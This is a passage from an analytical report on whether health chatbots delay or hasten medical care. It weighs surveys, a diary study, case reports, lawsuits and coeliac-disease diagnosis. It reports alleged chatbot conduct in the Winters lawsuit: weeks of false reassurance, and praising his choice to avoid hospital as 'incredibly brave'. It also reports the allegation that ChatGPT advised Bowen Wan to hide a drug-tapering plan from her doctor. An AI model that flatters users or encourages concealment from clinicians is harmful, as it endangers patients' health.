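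Oshi's 69% combines people who brought an existing appointment forward with people who made a new one. Respondents had digestive symptoms and were already using AI for them, so many may have been ill enough to see a doctor anyway. As well as seeking care sooner, many treated themselves on an AI tool's advice, with 42% adjusting a prescription medicine and 59% starting a supplement.

Despite these differences, more people report that a chatbot sent them towards a doctor than away from one, at least in the King's College London survey. That fits the vignette tests, in which chatbots often recommended a visit when self-care would have been enough. But some of the 21% who reported being sent away from a doctor may have been seriously ill.

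### A diary of four weeks

A diary records events in order, while people still remember them. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients in China who had a current health problem and expected to see a clinician several times in the coming month. They could use any chatbot, and many chose Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese one. Each day they described what they had asked, what they did about the answer and any clinician they had seen. The researchers interviewed them at the end.

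Some people went to a doctor sooner. One woman with an inflamed ear asked two chatbots, and both told her to have it examined at once, so she decided to go to hospital immediately. Another had put off a gynaecological check because she feared doctors would judge her, but went after a chatbot encouraged her.

Others used a chatbot to decide that they could wait. A chatbot told one participant that harmless changes last a day or two, while those caused by disease last more than three days and come with abdominal pain. She concluded that hers were harmless. A woman with a disease of the uterus held off when her doctor wanted to schedule surgery that day, so she could discuss it with the chatbot and her family. Chatbots can therefore delay care after the first appointment as well as before it. The researchers had chosen not to correct the chatbots' answers, so nobody checked whether these decisions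 were right.

Cao and colleagues' sample was small and unusual. They started with 42 people, but seven dropped out and they excluded ten whose entries were too brief or irrelevant. Of the remaining 25, 21 were women, all but one had a degree, and the average age was 25. Participants earned $1.50 for each diary entry about a consultation and nothing for a day without one, which gave them a reason to consult a chatbot. Of the 587 entries, 478 involved only a chatbot.

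Three participants had expected to see a clinician several times but made no visits in the four weeks. One of them had chest pain and was prone to palpitations. The visit counts alone can't show whether these people got better, couldn't get an appointment or relied too much on a chatbot's reassurance.

### What chat logs leave out

Chat logs don't rely on memory, because they record what people typed and when. Paruchuri and colleagues used them to find missing details and leading questions in real health conversations. But logs don't record what people do after the chat. If a woman asks about chest pain at 11pm and sends nothing more, researchers can't tell from the log whether she called an ambulance or went to sleep.

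OpenAI's report includes stories of what users did after consulting ChatGPT. In one, a woman suddenly lost her vision, and her family put it down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned that it could be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure and a stroke, and she went to hospital. The company chose the stories, so they show that a chatbot can speed up care but not how often it does.

### Why none of this measures delay

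A chatbot delayed someone's care if they would have seen a doctor sooner without it. Surveys cannot observe that, so pollsters ask people to judge it themselves. This is hard to do months later, and the answer may depend on how the illness turned out. Someone whose cough became pneumonia may blame the chatbot, while someone whose cough cleared up may have forgotten the conversation. Pollsters also usually don't know whether the chatbot's advice was wrong, as researchers in trust experiments do.

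Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because people who put off seeing doctors may be more likely to ask a chatbot. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people with a new symptom wait eight weeks to see a doctor, and the other 600 wait two weeks. The chatbot doesn't change how long anyone waits, but 60% of the first group ask it and only 20% of the second group do.

| | Postponers (8 weeks) | Others (2 weeks) | Average wait |
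|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot | 240 | 120 | 6 weeks |
| Did not ask | 160 | 480 | 3.5 weeks |

Chatbot users wait two and a half weeks longer to see a doctor, but the chatbot causes none of the delay. Bias can also make chatbots seem to speed up care, because people with frightening symptoms may both ask a chatbot and book an appointment quickly.

People who wait longer to see a doctor also have more time to consult a chatbot. A woman who finds a lump on Monday and sees her doctor on Tuesday has one evening to ask, while a woman who waits two months has about sixty. Even if both were equally inclined to use chatbots, the one who waited would be more likely to have used one.

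Surveys also miss some of the most important cases of delayed care. People who died or became too ill to answer after a false reassurance are not in the data, and people with an undiagnosed disease do not yet know they have a delay to report.

### A study that could measure it

A better study would link people's health chats to their medical records. Researchers would recruit participants while they were well and ask permission to see the times and contents of their chats, along with their visits, tests and diagnoses. They would also send everyone a short monthly questionnaire about new symptoms, because people who don't use chatbots have no chats showing when a symptom began. For each symptom, the researchers could then count the days from when it began to the first visit and to the diagnosis, and note whether the visit was needed.

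Researchers would have to measure the delay from the day each participant's symptom began, and count someone as a chatbot user only from the moment they asked a chatbot. Otherwise, chatbot use could appear to cause delay simply because people who wait longer to see a doctor have more time to ask. Researchers could also compare people with similar symptoms, incomes and past habits of seeing doctors, but they could never be sure that they had measured every difference.

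Randomisation would be more convincing. Researchers could encourage a random half of the participants to use a chatbot for new symptoms and leave the other half to do as they pleased, then compare the two halves as wholes, whoever followed the suggestion. Postponers would be spread about evenly between them. The price is size. If encouragement raised chatbot use by 30 percentage points, and using one added five days to the wait, the halves would differ by only 1.5 days on average. With waits that typically vary by 30 days around the average, the standard formula gives

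n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 1.5² ≈ 6,300

people with a new symptom in each half, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few of them would have a serious disease, so a study of late diagnosis would need many more. For a disease such as coeliac disease, which can take years to diagnose, it would also need to run for years.

A study of this size is feasible, since the Fitbit study by Breda and colleagues was about as large. That study relied on participants to report their own diagnoses, which linked records would make unnecessary. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle. In KFF's March poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, although 41% of those who use AI for health had uploaded some. People willing to share both their chats and their records may not be typical.

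No published study seems to have linked chats with a general-purpose chatbot to medical records in this way. In November 2026, Apple and OpenEvidence, a clinical AI company, launched a study of conversational health AI. Its aims include finding out what drives consumers' trust and how good the answers are (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*). A study like this could also measure how long participants waited to see a doctor if it had their medical records and a comparison group.

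## Case reports and lawsuits over delayed care

Researchers have not yet linked chats to medical records, so case reports and lawsuits offer the closest view of a chatbot's part in delayed care. A case report is a doctor's published account of one patient. A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, and it gives one side's version of events. Either may include what a person typed, what the chatbot replied and what doctors later found, details that surveys don't provide.

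A single case, if its facts are right, shows one way that using a chatbot can lead to harm. For example, a man with a warning sign of stroke might ask a chatbot about it, feel relieved and stay at home. Developers who learn of the case can try to prevent others like it. But the case cannot show how often this happens, because it leaves out everyone who asked the same question and went to hospital. It also cannot show whether the man would have called an ambulance that night without the chatbot.

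### Double vision after a heart procedure

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024), a report from a Swiss hospital, describes the best-documented case of delay. In a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), part of the brain briefly loses its blood supply, causing stroke symptoms that soon pass. It needs urgent attention because a full stroke may follow within days.

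The patient was a 63-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. Doctors had treated it with catheter ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue. In the days afterwards he had brief double vision and contacted the doctor who had done the procedure. The doctor called it a harmless after-effect, but told him to see a GP or go to an emergency department if the double vision returned.

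When the visual disturbance came back, he asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" ChatGPT replied that it was possible, though not one of the most common side effects, and listed medication, changes in blood pressure and irritated nerves as possible causes. It advised him to tell his doctor but added that such disturbances usually improve on their own within a short time, and he stayed at home.

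About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. At the hospital, his left hand was numb, tingling and clumsy. Scans showed no stroke, and the symptoms cleared within an hour of his arrival on the stroke unit. The doctors diagnosed a TIA, changed his blood thinner, added other drugs and sent him home after two days with no lasting problems.

The report's title puts too much of the blame on ChatGPT. Saenger and colleagues also write of an erroneous diagnosis, but ChatGPT made no diagnosis. It gave a true answer to a general question but failed to mention stroke, a serious omission for someone who had just had a heart procedure. The man had already thought of stroke. He told his doctors he had hoped for a milder explanation that would save him a trip to hospital, and he did not mention stroke in his question. Some of the Oxford participants did much the same when they asked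 only whether their symptoms could be due to stress.

Saenger and colleagues then asked ChatGPT directly whether the visual disturbances could be a stroke, and it responded with advice not to delay seeking care. The wording mattered, but Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave a better answer to the man's original question. Its response mentioned tiny clots travelling to the brain and included advice to see a doctor right away.

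It is hard to say how much sooner he would have gone to hospital without ChatGPT. He already had correct instructions from a doctor and did not follow them, and the same doctor had been the first to reassure him. People also explain away these symptoms without a chatbot. In *Delay in Seeking Medical Help following Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or “Mini-Stroke”*, 13 participants had not recognised their symptoms as a TIA. One remembered a television advert about stroke, checked in a mirror that his mouth was not drooping, and waited more than a day. Another rang an optician. Doctors make the same mistake. In *Service factors causing delay in specialist assessment for TIA and minor stroke*, a GP blamed a woman's arm and leg symptoms on shingles.

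However, ChatGPT's reply probably helped to keep the Swiss patient at home, though it may not have been the only reason. He found the doctors' explanation partly incomprehensible and the chatbot's reply a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment".

### Winters v. OpenAI

On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him. The details come from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, and no court has tested them.

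Winters had been ill on and off since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 they diagnosed an overgrowth of bacteria in his small intestine and chronic inflammation of the prostate. He started using ChatGPT that June, at first mostly for everyday questions and Bible study. According to the complaint, ChatGPT less often advised him to consult a professional as his conversations grew longer and more personal.

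| Date | What Winters alleges |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2024 | He asks about a numb thigh. ChatGPT lists causes, explains when to seek care and advises him to consult a healthcare provider. |
| 4 June 2025 | He becomes dizzy at home and enters his blood pressure readings. ChatGPT calls his vital signs normal and mentions a neurologist only in passing. |
| 8 June | Dizziness forces him to stop in the middle of a sermon. Emergency medical staff examine him and say he appears stable. ChatGPT later tells him to "take it easy" and that he will improve. |
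| Soon afterwards | ChatGPT attributes his symptoms to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It says he is already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend. |
| 10 June | Too dizzy to walk, he crawls to the bathroom. He sends a photograph of the floor between him and his recliner, and ChatGPT explains how to get back to the chair. |
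| June | He writes that people at his church think he is crazy for not going to hospital. ChatGPT calls his choice "incredibly brave". |
| About two weeks before the embolism | ChatGPT says he is "nowhere near" the number or severity of episodes that leaves people permanently bedbound, and that resting in his recliner is protecting his future. |
| Hours before the embolism | He reports tenderness in his groin and asks whether to go to hospital. ChatGPT says it is very likely a minor part of his existing problems and "not something dangerous". |
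| 13 July | He has chest pain, palpitations and trouble breathing, and calls 911. Doctors find massive clots in both lungs. |

Winters survived but needed inpatient rehabilitation. For several weeks, he also needed his family's help to walk, eat and dress. One of his doctors wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Even if a court accepts that, it would have to decide whether the company should have foreseen that people would use ChatGPT in place of medical professionals. Winters is asking for damages, a jury trial and an order requiring better safeguards. No ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

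The complaint contains two explanations of the harm that imply very different delays. Winters says in a Tech Justice Law press release, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, that he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. His doctors said that smaller clots had possibly caused the earlier symptoms. If a clot caused the dizziness on 4 June, the diagnosis came 39 days after that first sign.

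The doctors also concluded that the large embolism developed because he had moved so little. Weeks in a recliner cannot explain a clot that was already there on 4 June, before he started resting. If the dizziness had another cause and the clots formed later, the delay in diagnosing them was shorter, perhaps only hours or days. Most of the harm would then have come from the advice to rest rather than from a missed diagnosis. Both explanations could also be partly true, if small clots came first and the lack of movement led to larger ones.

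Here too, it is uncertain what would have happened without ChatGPT. Emergency staff saw Winters on 8 June and did not take him to hospital, and doctors had previously failed to explain his symptoms, so a visit in mid-June might not have led to a scan of his lungs. But by his account, he kept asking ChatGPT whether it was sure he did not need professional help, so he seems to have been open to advice to go. His wife is a registered nurse, and people at his church thought he should be in hospital. If ChatGPT had agreed with them instead of praising his decision to stay at home, he might well have gone. If the allegations are true, the chatbot seems to have had more influence than in the Swiss case, where the man asked one question and waited a day.

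The lawyers chose the quotations from more than a year of conversations, and they sometimes claim more in their summaries than the quotations support. For example, they write that ChatGPT told Winters his condition was not yet serious, but the quoted sentence is about whether he would end up permanently bedbound. The full chat log could make the reply look better or worse.

The complaint also cites the Mount Sinai finding that ChatGPT Health missed over half of emergencies, but Winters used the older GPT-4o. The lawyers misdescribe the study's suicide crisis banners as advice to go to an emergency room. Winters's own chat log is much better evidence of what happened to him.

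### Two cases about treatment advice

Two other cases that people often cite as examples of chatbot misdiagnosis did not begin with someone asking what was causing a symptom. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital.

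The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible, but it cannot show whether ChatGPT told him to eat bromide or only listed it as a substitute for another purpose, such as cleaning.

In the other case, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, they allege that GPT-4o generated a plan for their 31-year-old daughter to reduce her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days. She worried that the drug affected her speech in job interviews. She died in February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI said that she had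 used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. No court has decided whether stopping the drug contributed to her death.

Wan already had a diagnosis, and the man who ate bromide had been trying to improve his diet. Their cases are relevant to whether chatbots give safe advice about medicines and chemicals, but don't show how well chatbots judge new symptoms. The Wan case does bear on delayed care, because her parents allege that before an appointment on 29 January, ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. If so, the advice may have deprived the doctor of a chance to intervene two weeks before she died.

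### When a chatbot was right and doctors were not

A chatbot can also shorten a delay. In 2023, the American news programme Today reported on a boy whose pain began when he was four. He saw 17 doctors over three years, and none found the cause. His mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, along with details such as his refusal to sit cross-legged. The chatbot suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place, so the cord stretches as the child grows. She took the idea to a new neurosurgeon, who confirmed it from the scan and operated.

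This case is good evidence of one way a chatbot can help, because a specialist confirmed its suggestion on existing images. It also shows how a chatbot might shorten the delay after the first visit to a doctor. Each specialist had dealt with part of the problem, whereas the mother could put everything into one conversation. But she had three years of observations and a written scan report, which someone with a new symptom does not have. The scan may also have been enough for another surgeon to make the diagnosis without ChatGPT.

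Fox News reported a less straightforward success in 2025. Doctors had told a 40-year-old American woman that she had rheumatoid arthritis and acid reflux, but ChatGPT suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid. She insisted on a blood test, which supported the suggestion, and a scan then found two small cancers in her thyroid.

She credited ChatGPT with saving her life, but the evidence doesn't show that it did. ChatGPT had not suggested cancer, and some small thyroid cancers never cause harm. The blood markers of Hashimoto's disease are common in people who feel well, so a positive result would not prove that the disease was causing her joint and stomach pain. Still, without ChatGPT's suggestion, she probably would not have had the blood test or the scan at that point.

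Chatbot advice has also led people to go to hospital in emergencies, as in OpenAI's story of the woman who suddenly lost her vision. Her family, rather than the chatbot, offered the harmless explanation, which makes the story almost the reverse of the Swiss case. OpenAI published no medical records with the story, so outsiders can't check how serious her condition was or whether she would have gone to hospital anyway. The evidence for the Swiss case is better, because doctors examined the patient and published the wording of the exchange.

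### How the delays developed

The Swiss case and Winters' allegations follow a similar course. The early symptoms came and went or seemed manageable, so each man could reasonably hope they were harmless. ChatGPT then offered an explanation that fitted what he knew about himself, such as a recent procedure or a long history of illness. Such explanations are hard to reject because they are often right. Double vision can follow a heart procedure for harmless reasons, and dizziness usually has nothing to do with a clot.

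In the Swiss case, ChatGPT reassured the man once, after his doctor had already done so. The second opinion may have seemed like independent support for the first, but ChatGPT had only what he typed, which didn't mention that the double vision was recurring. Winters alleges that ChatGPT reassured him for weeks. If it attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia early on and then explained each new one the same way, even crawling to the bathroom could have looked like part of a known condition instead of a reason to reconsider.

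A doctor who sees a patient twice might notice that he walked in the first time and needed a wheelchair the second. A chatbot depends on the user to describe the change, and even then may treat each message as a request for help with the immediate problem. In the alleged exchange on 10 June, for example, Winters asked how to get back to his chair and ChatGPT told him, although the more important question was why he could no longer walk.

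Both men called an ambulance only when their symptoms returned or became much worse. But this pattern partly reflects which cases people report. People who go to hospital soon after the first reassuring answer, or who stay at home and recover, have no harmful delay to report. Many others may therefore receive similar reassurance without coming to harm.

### Which cases become public

Harm from a chatbot is newsworthy partly because it is new. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises the New York Post for turning the restrained bromide report into a story about "dangerous ChatGPT advice". Mistakes by doctors get less attention because they are familiar. *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke* reports that doctors at one Japanese hospital failed to diagnose and start treating a stroke at first contact in 49 of 408 patients (12%). Because of the delay, 18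 of these patients missed a chance of effective treatment. These figures show that delayed stroke diagnosis is too common to be news in itself, but they can't be compared with a chatbot's error rate because the patients had already reached a hospital.

Selective reporting can also make chatbots look better than they are. People who recover can tell their stories, and companies can promote the best ones. A parent who takes a chatbot's wrong suggestion to three specialists and pays for an unnecessary scan is unlikely to appear on television. Some of the worst harms stay hidden. If someone dies at home after false reassurance, the family may never read the chat, and a doctor who does not ask about chatbots will not record that the patient used one.

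Which cases get reported can greatly change how reliable chatbots appear. Suppose 100,000 people with a serious illness ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and it advises 90,000 of them well and falsely reassures 10,000. The table shows the mix of stories the public would see if one kind were ten times as likely to be published as the other.

| Chance that a case becomes public | Stories of harm | Stories of success | Apparent failure rate |
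|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 1 in 1,000, success 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Harm 1 in 10,000, success 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 90 | 1% |

The true failure rate is 10% in both rows. Collecting more stories would not correct the error, because they would be selected in the same way.

Sudden illnesses are also more likely than slow ones to appear in published cases, because a clot or stroke leaves a dated hospital record and a chat from the same week. Someone who spends three extra years tired and bloated has no single event from which to trace the mistake, and may have deleted the chat long before anyone finds the cause.

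## Coeliac disease: how a chatbot could lengthen or shorten the wait for a diagnosis

Coeliac disease is a slow illness, and no published study seems to have measured whether chatbots delay or speed up its diagnosis. The possible effects described here are inferred from the nature of the disease, its tests and the way people use chatbots.

In coeliac disease, the immune system attacks the body's own tissues when a person eats gluten, a protein in wheat, barley and rye. The attack damages the lining of the small bowel, which then absorbs fewer nutrients. The only treatment is a strict gluten-free diet for life. Without it, people can develop anaemia, weak bones, fertility problems, nerve damage and, rarely, cancer of the small bowel.

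### Why so many cases go unnoticed

About 1 in 100 people in the UK have coeliac disease. Doctors have diagnosed only 36% of them, according to *Diagnosis and management of coeliac disease* (2026), a guide for health professionals from the patient charity Coeliac UK. The 36% figure seems to come from a 2021 University of Nottingham report that Coeliac UK lists as unpublished, so outsiders can't check it.

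The charity also estimates that 500,000 people are undiagnosed, but it has rounded up, as the other two figures give roughly 440,000 in a population of about 69 million. Coeliac UK's *Awareness Month* page describes all of these people as having symptoms, but the 1 in 100 figure comes from studies that tested samples of the general population, so it probably includes some people who feel well.

People who do have symptoms can easily blame something else. Violato and Gray surveyed people with a diagnosis for *The impact of diagnosis on health-related quality of life* (2019), and 70% recalled abdominal pain or bloating beforehand, 61% diarrhoea and 59% chronic fatigue. Irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), a common condition that does not damage the bowel, causes similar gut symptoms. In a poll reported in Bayside Radio's *Warning for Wales over undiagnosed coeliac disease* (2026), 43% of Welsh adults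 dismissed persistent tiredness as normal, and 27% would not speak to a GP about symptoms linked to the disease.

Doctors also miss coeliac disease. In the Danish survey by Kårhus and colleagues, patients most often attributed the delay after their first visit to doctors not taking them seriously or investigating other conditions. GPs see few new cases to learn from. *Testing for coeliac disease rarely leads to a diagnosis* reports 21 new diagnoses in a year across 49 general practices with 207,200 patients. At that rate, an average practice would find one new case about every two years, among many patients whose tiredness and bloating have other causes.

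### Where the 13-year figure comes from

Coeliac UK often states that adults wait an average of 13 years for a diagnosis. The figure goes back to a survey that Gray and Papanicolas posted to 2,000 of the charity's members in 2007 and reported in *Impact of symptoms on quality of life before and after diagnosis* (2010). The 788 who replied recalled having symptoms for a mean of 13.2 years before diagnosis. Violato and Gray repeated the survey in 2015 and found a mean of 12.8 years, and the charity's campaign document *50% diagnosed by 2025* cites this second survey. Both surveys also included people diagnosed as children.

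The mean wait of thirteen years is longer than the typical wait because a minority of respondents waited very long. Gray and Papanicolas also grouped 605 of the respondents by how long they had had symptoms. About 46% had waited less than five years and 26% more than twenty, so the median must lie between five and ten years.

The surveys also measure the wait from the first symptom of any kind. Coeliac disease can begin at any age, so a headache or constipation that started ten years before diagnosis may have had another cause. On average, bloating or abdominal pain had lasted 7.9 years before diagnosis, and chronic fatigue 7.1 years.

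Newer and foreign figures are mostly lower:

| Who | Measured from | Mean time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| UK charity members, 2007 | First symptom | 13.2 years |
| UK charity members, 2015 | First symptom | 12.8 years |
| Those in the 2015 survey diagnosed in 2012–2015 | First symptom | 11 years |
| Swedish society members | First symptom | 9.7 years |
| Polish society members | First symptom | 7.3 years |
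| Danish society members | First symptom | 5.8 years |
| Americans with private insurance | Diagnosis of a condition that raises the risk | About 3 years |

The Polish figure comes from *The impact of symptoms on quality of life before and after diagnosis*, which was modelled on the British survey. The American figure comes from *Delay in Celiac Disease Diagnosis Among Patients with High-Risk Screening Conditions* (Zylberberg, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which used insurance claims instead of patients' memories. But it measured the delay from a different starting point, and its records run only from 2007 to 2022. *Even when there are signs of celiac disease, diagnosis can be delayed* (Ratner, 2025) puts the longest delays in that study at 15 years, which is about the longest that the records could contain.

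These averages do not yet show whether chatbots have changed the wait for a diagnosis. Nearly all the patients received their diagnoses before chatbots became popular, and none of the surveys asked about chatbot use.

### Tests that work only if the patient eats gluten

The first test is a blood test for antibodies that the immune system makes in response to gluten, usually tTG antibodies. The laboratory also measures the patient's total IgA, the class of antibody that the standard test detects, because some people make too little of it for the test to work. If the antibody test is positive, the GP refers the patient to a specialist, who often confirms the disease by passing a camera into the small bowel and taking a small sample of its lining (a biopsy).

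Some adults can now skip the biopsy. Under British guidelines published in 2026, a specialist may diagnose an adult with symptoms whose tTG level is at least ten times the upper limit of normal, as AGA's *UK guideline opens a no-biopsy path to celiac diagnosis* reports. (AGA is the American Gastroenterological Association.)

All of these tests look for the body's reaction to gluten, and that reaction fades when the patient stops eating gluten. NICE, which writes guidelines for the NHS, therefore advises people to eat some gluten in more than one meal every day for at least six weeks before the blood test. Coeliac UK puts the amount at 3–6 grams a day, or about two slices of bread. Patients should also keep eating gluten after a positive blood test, until a specialist has confirmed the diagnosis.

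How quickly the blood test turns negative is less certain than the advice suggests. The evidence comes from people who started a gluten-free diet after diagnosis and were then retested. *Celiac Disease in Adult Patients* followed 51 adults who kept strictly to the diet. *Quality of Life and Psychological Disorders in Coeliac Disease* gives results for 69 Italian patients who tested positive at the start, and *Prospective longitudinal study* covers newly diagnosed children.

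| Share with a positive tTG test | At diagnosis | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on a strict diet | 94% | 80% | 51% |
| Italian patients | 100% | – | 33% |
| Children | – | 48% | 34% |

Coeliac UK warns that cutting down on gluten is very likely to make blood test results inaccurate. That warning looks too strong for an adult who stopped eating gluten a month ago, since four in five of the adults studied on a strict gluten-free diet still tested positive after six months. Adults who only partly kept to the diet showed no significant fall in tTG, the antibody the test measures. But after a year of strict avoidance, the test misses about half of adults with the disease. Children's antibodies seem to fall sooner.

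There are good reasons to follow the advice anyway. Someone whose antibodies were only just above the limit could fall below it within weeks, and these averages would not show it. A patient whose level dropped from twelve times the limit to six would still test positive, but would no longer qualify for the shorter route to diagnosis, which skips the biopsy.

### Three replies to the same message

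Suppose a 31-year-old woman with undiagnosed coeliac disease tells a chatbot that she has been bloated and exhausted for four months, and asks what to do. It is fairly clear that she needs a routine GP appointment, a blood test, and a warning not to change her diet before the test. Persistent unexplained gut symptoms and prolonged fatigue are each on Coeliac UK's list of reasons for testing, which it adapted from national guidance. The table shows what could happen to her after each of three invented replies.

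| | Diet first | Test first | IBS or stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's advice | Try a few weeks without gluten | Ask a GP for a coeliac blood test and keep eating gluten | It is probably IBS, made worse by stress |
| Month 1 | The bloating eases, so she stays off gluten | The test is positive and the GP refers her | She drinks less coffee and tries to sleep more |
| Month 3 | She feels well and sees no need for a doctor | A specialist confirms the disease and she gives up gluten | The symptoms come and go |
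| Month 12 | A GP finds that she is low in iron and tests for coeliac disease. The result is negative | She feels much better and has follow-up checks | She now writes to the chatbot about "my IBS" |
| Later | She has to eat gluten for six weeks and repeat the test, or the GP looks for another cause | Her close relatives have tests too | A complication eventually prompts the test |

A chatbot could easily give the harmless-sounding advice to try a gluten-free diet. "Would cutting out gluten help?" is the kind of leading question that Paruchuri and colleagues found in real health conversations, and a chatbot could truthfully reply that it helps some people. As in the Swiss stroke case, the danger would be an omission, here the warning to get tested before cutting out gluten. That warning needs to be in the first reply, because many users never send a second message.

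Feeling better might then lead her to conclude, wrongly, that she has a mild intolerance and has solved the problem. People without coeliac disease can also feel better when they give up bread and pasta, so Coeliac UK's *BSG Guideline on the diagnosis and management of adult coeliac disease* cautions that improvement on a gluten-free diet does not by itself indicate the disease.

The best-known risk of giving up gluten before a test is a false negative, but never being tested is probably more common. Suppose 100 people with coeliac disease give up gluten completely and feel better, and 30 of them ask for a blood test a year later. Based on figures for adults on a strict diet, about 15 of the 30 would test negative. The other 70 would have no result. The 30 is a guess, but untested people will outnumber those with false negatives unless most people seek a test after they feel better.

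A good GP can put this right by asking what she eats. She would then have to go back to eating the food that made her ill, and after a year of feeling well she might refuse. If she does, the GP should refer her to a specialist and explain that a biopsy may be inconclusive, according to Patient.info's *Coeliac disease*.

She has at least stumbled on the right treatment, a gluten-free diet, but she has less reason to follow it strictly. If she avoids gluten only for comfort, she may still eat birthday cake, which she probably wouldn't do if she knew that gluten damages her bowel. Without a diagnosis, she also misses the follow-up checks on her bones and nutrient levels, and her parents, siblings and children don't learn that they have about a 1 in 10 chance of having the disease.

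A chatbot reply that suggests testing first could save time both before and after the patient sees a doctor. Most of the possible saving comes after the first visit, because that is when most of the average wait occurs. Gray and Papanicolas found that people diagnosed after 2000 had seen a GP about their symptoms an average of seven times before diagnosis. A patient who asked for the test by name at the first visit might avoid several of the later ones.

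Doctors sometimes dismiss patients who ask about coeliac disease. Coeliac UK describes a woman called Mita who suspected she had it, but whose doctor put her symptoms down to stress. She was diagnosed only after a hospital doctor took her seriously when she was 25. A chatbot could help a patient like her by pointing to the national guidance, which is harder for a doctor to dismiss than a patient's suspicion.

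A chatbot's advice can also affect diagnosis after the blood test. The NHS aims to perform the biopsy within six weeks of referral, but waits can be longer, and a patient with a positive blood test will be tempted to stop eating gluten at once. If she does so because a chatbot told her it was fine, the biopsy result could be unreliable. After a negative blood test, a chatbot that told a patient she could never have coeliac disease would be giving false reassurance, because the test can miss the disease and the disease can develop later.

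Most people who follow this advice and have a blood test will not have coeliac disease. If 1 in 50 people with these symptoms had it, it would take 50 tests to find one case. That is a small burden compared with the needless trips to an emergency department that over-triage can cause.

A chatbot that attributes bloating and fatigue to IBS would usually be right, or at least not badly wrong, because most people with these symptoms don't have coeliac disease. But NICE recommends a coeliac test before a doctor diagnoses IBS. According to *50% diagnosed by 2025*, about a quarter of people with coeliac disease had previously been diagnosed with IBS or treated for it, and the median delay after an IBS diagnosis was 7.1 years. Both figures need caution, because the charity's footnote for them cites NHS waiting-time statistics, an unlikely source.

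If she already suspected stress, the reply would give her what Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call false confirmation. Once she starts writing "my IBS", the chatbot may treat the label as fact and attribute each new symptom to IBS, much as Winters alleges ChatGPT did with dysautonomia.

Good advice about IBS could even lengthen the delay. ConsultantLive's *AI tools fall short for dietary recommendations for managing IBS* reports that ChatGPT's dietary advice mostly followed the guidelines. One common IBS diet restricts wheat, so it could ease her symptoms and lower her antibodies before anyone mentions coeliac disease. She might also take iron tablets for her tiredness, since Oshi Health's survey found that people with digestive complaints do start supplements on an AI tool's advice. The tablets could correct the anaemia that would have led a doctor to test her.

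This route probably does the most harm, because she stays ill. Violato and Gray asked people to describe their health before diagnosis and at the time of the survey, then scored the answers on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. The average rose from 0.65 to 0.85. The Swedish survey, *Delay to celiac disease diagnosis and its implications*, found almost the same rise, from 0.66 to 0.86. If a missed diagnosis lowers health by 0.2 on this scale, five years of delay equal the loss of one year of full health (5 × 0.2 = 1). People who now feel well may remember the bad years as worse than they were, so the true loss could be smaller.

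### How chatbots answer questions about coeliac disease

Nobody knows how often current chatbots give each of these three replies. The published tests use questions that name coeliac disease, so they don't measure whether a chatbot would suggest it from symptoms alone, which is the step that matters most to an undiagnosed person.

In *Performance of large language models in answering frequently‐asked questions on celiac disease* (Valitutti, 2026), six paediatric gastroenterologists rated how ChatGPT-4, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all now old models, answered 12 common questions. The average score was 4.3 out of 5, and Gemini did best. Answers about managing the disease, which mainly means following a gluten-free diet, scored 4.4, compared with 4.2 for answers about diagnosis. The difference was statistically significant but small, and a set of answers averaging 4.2 could still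 include a bad one about eating gluten before a test. The doctors rated the answers higher for clarity (4.56) than for accuracy (4.26), and a reader without medical knowledge can judge only the clarity.

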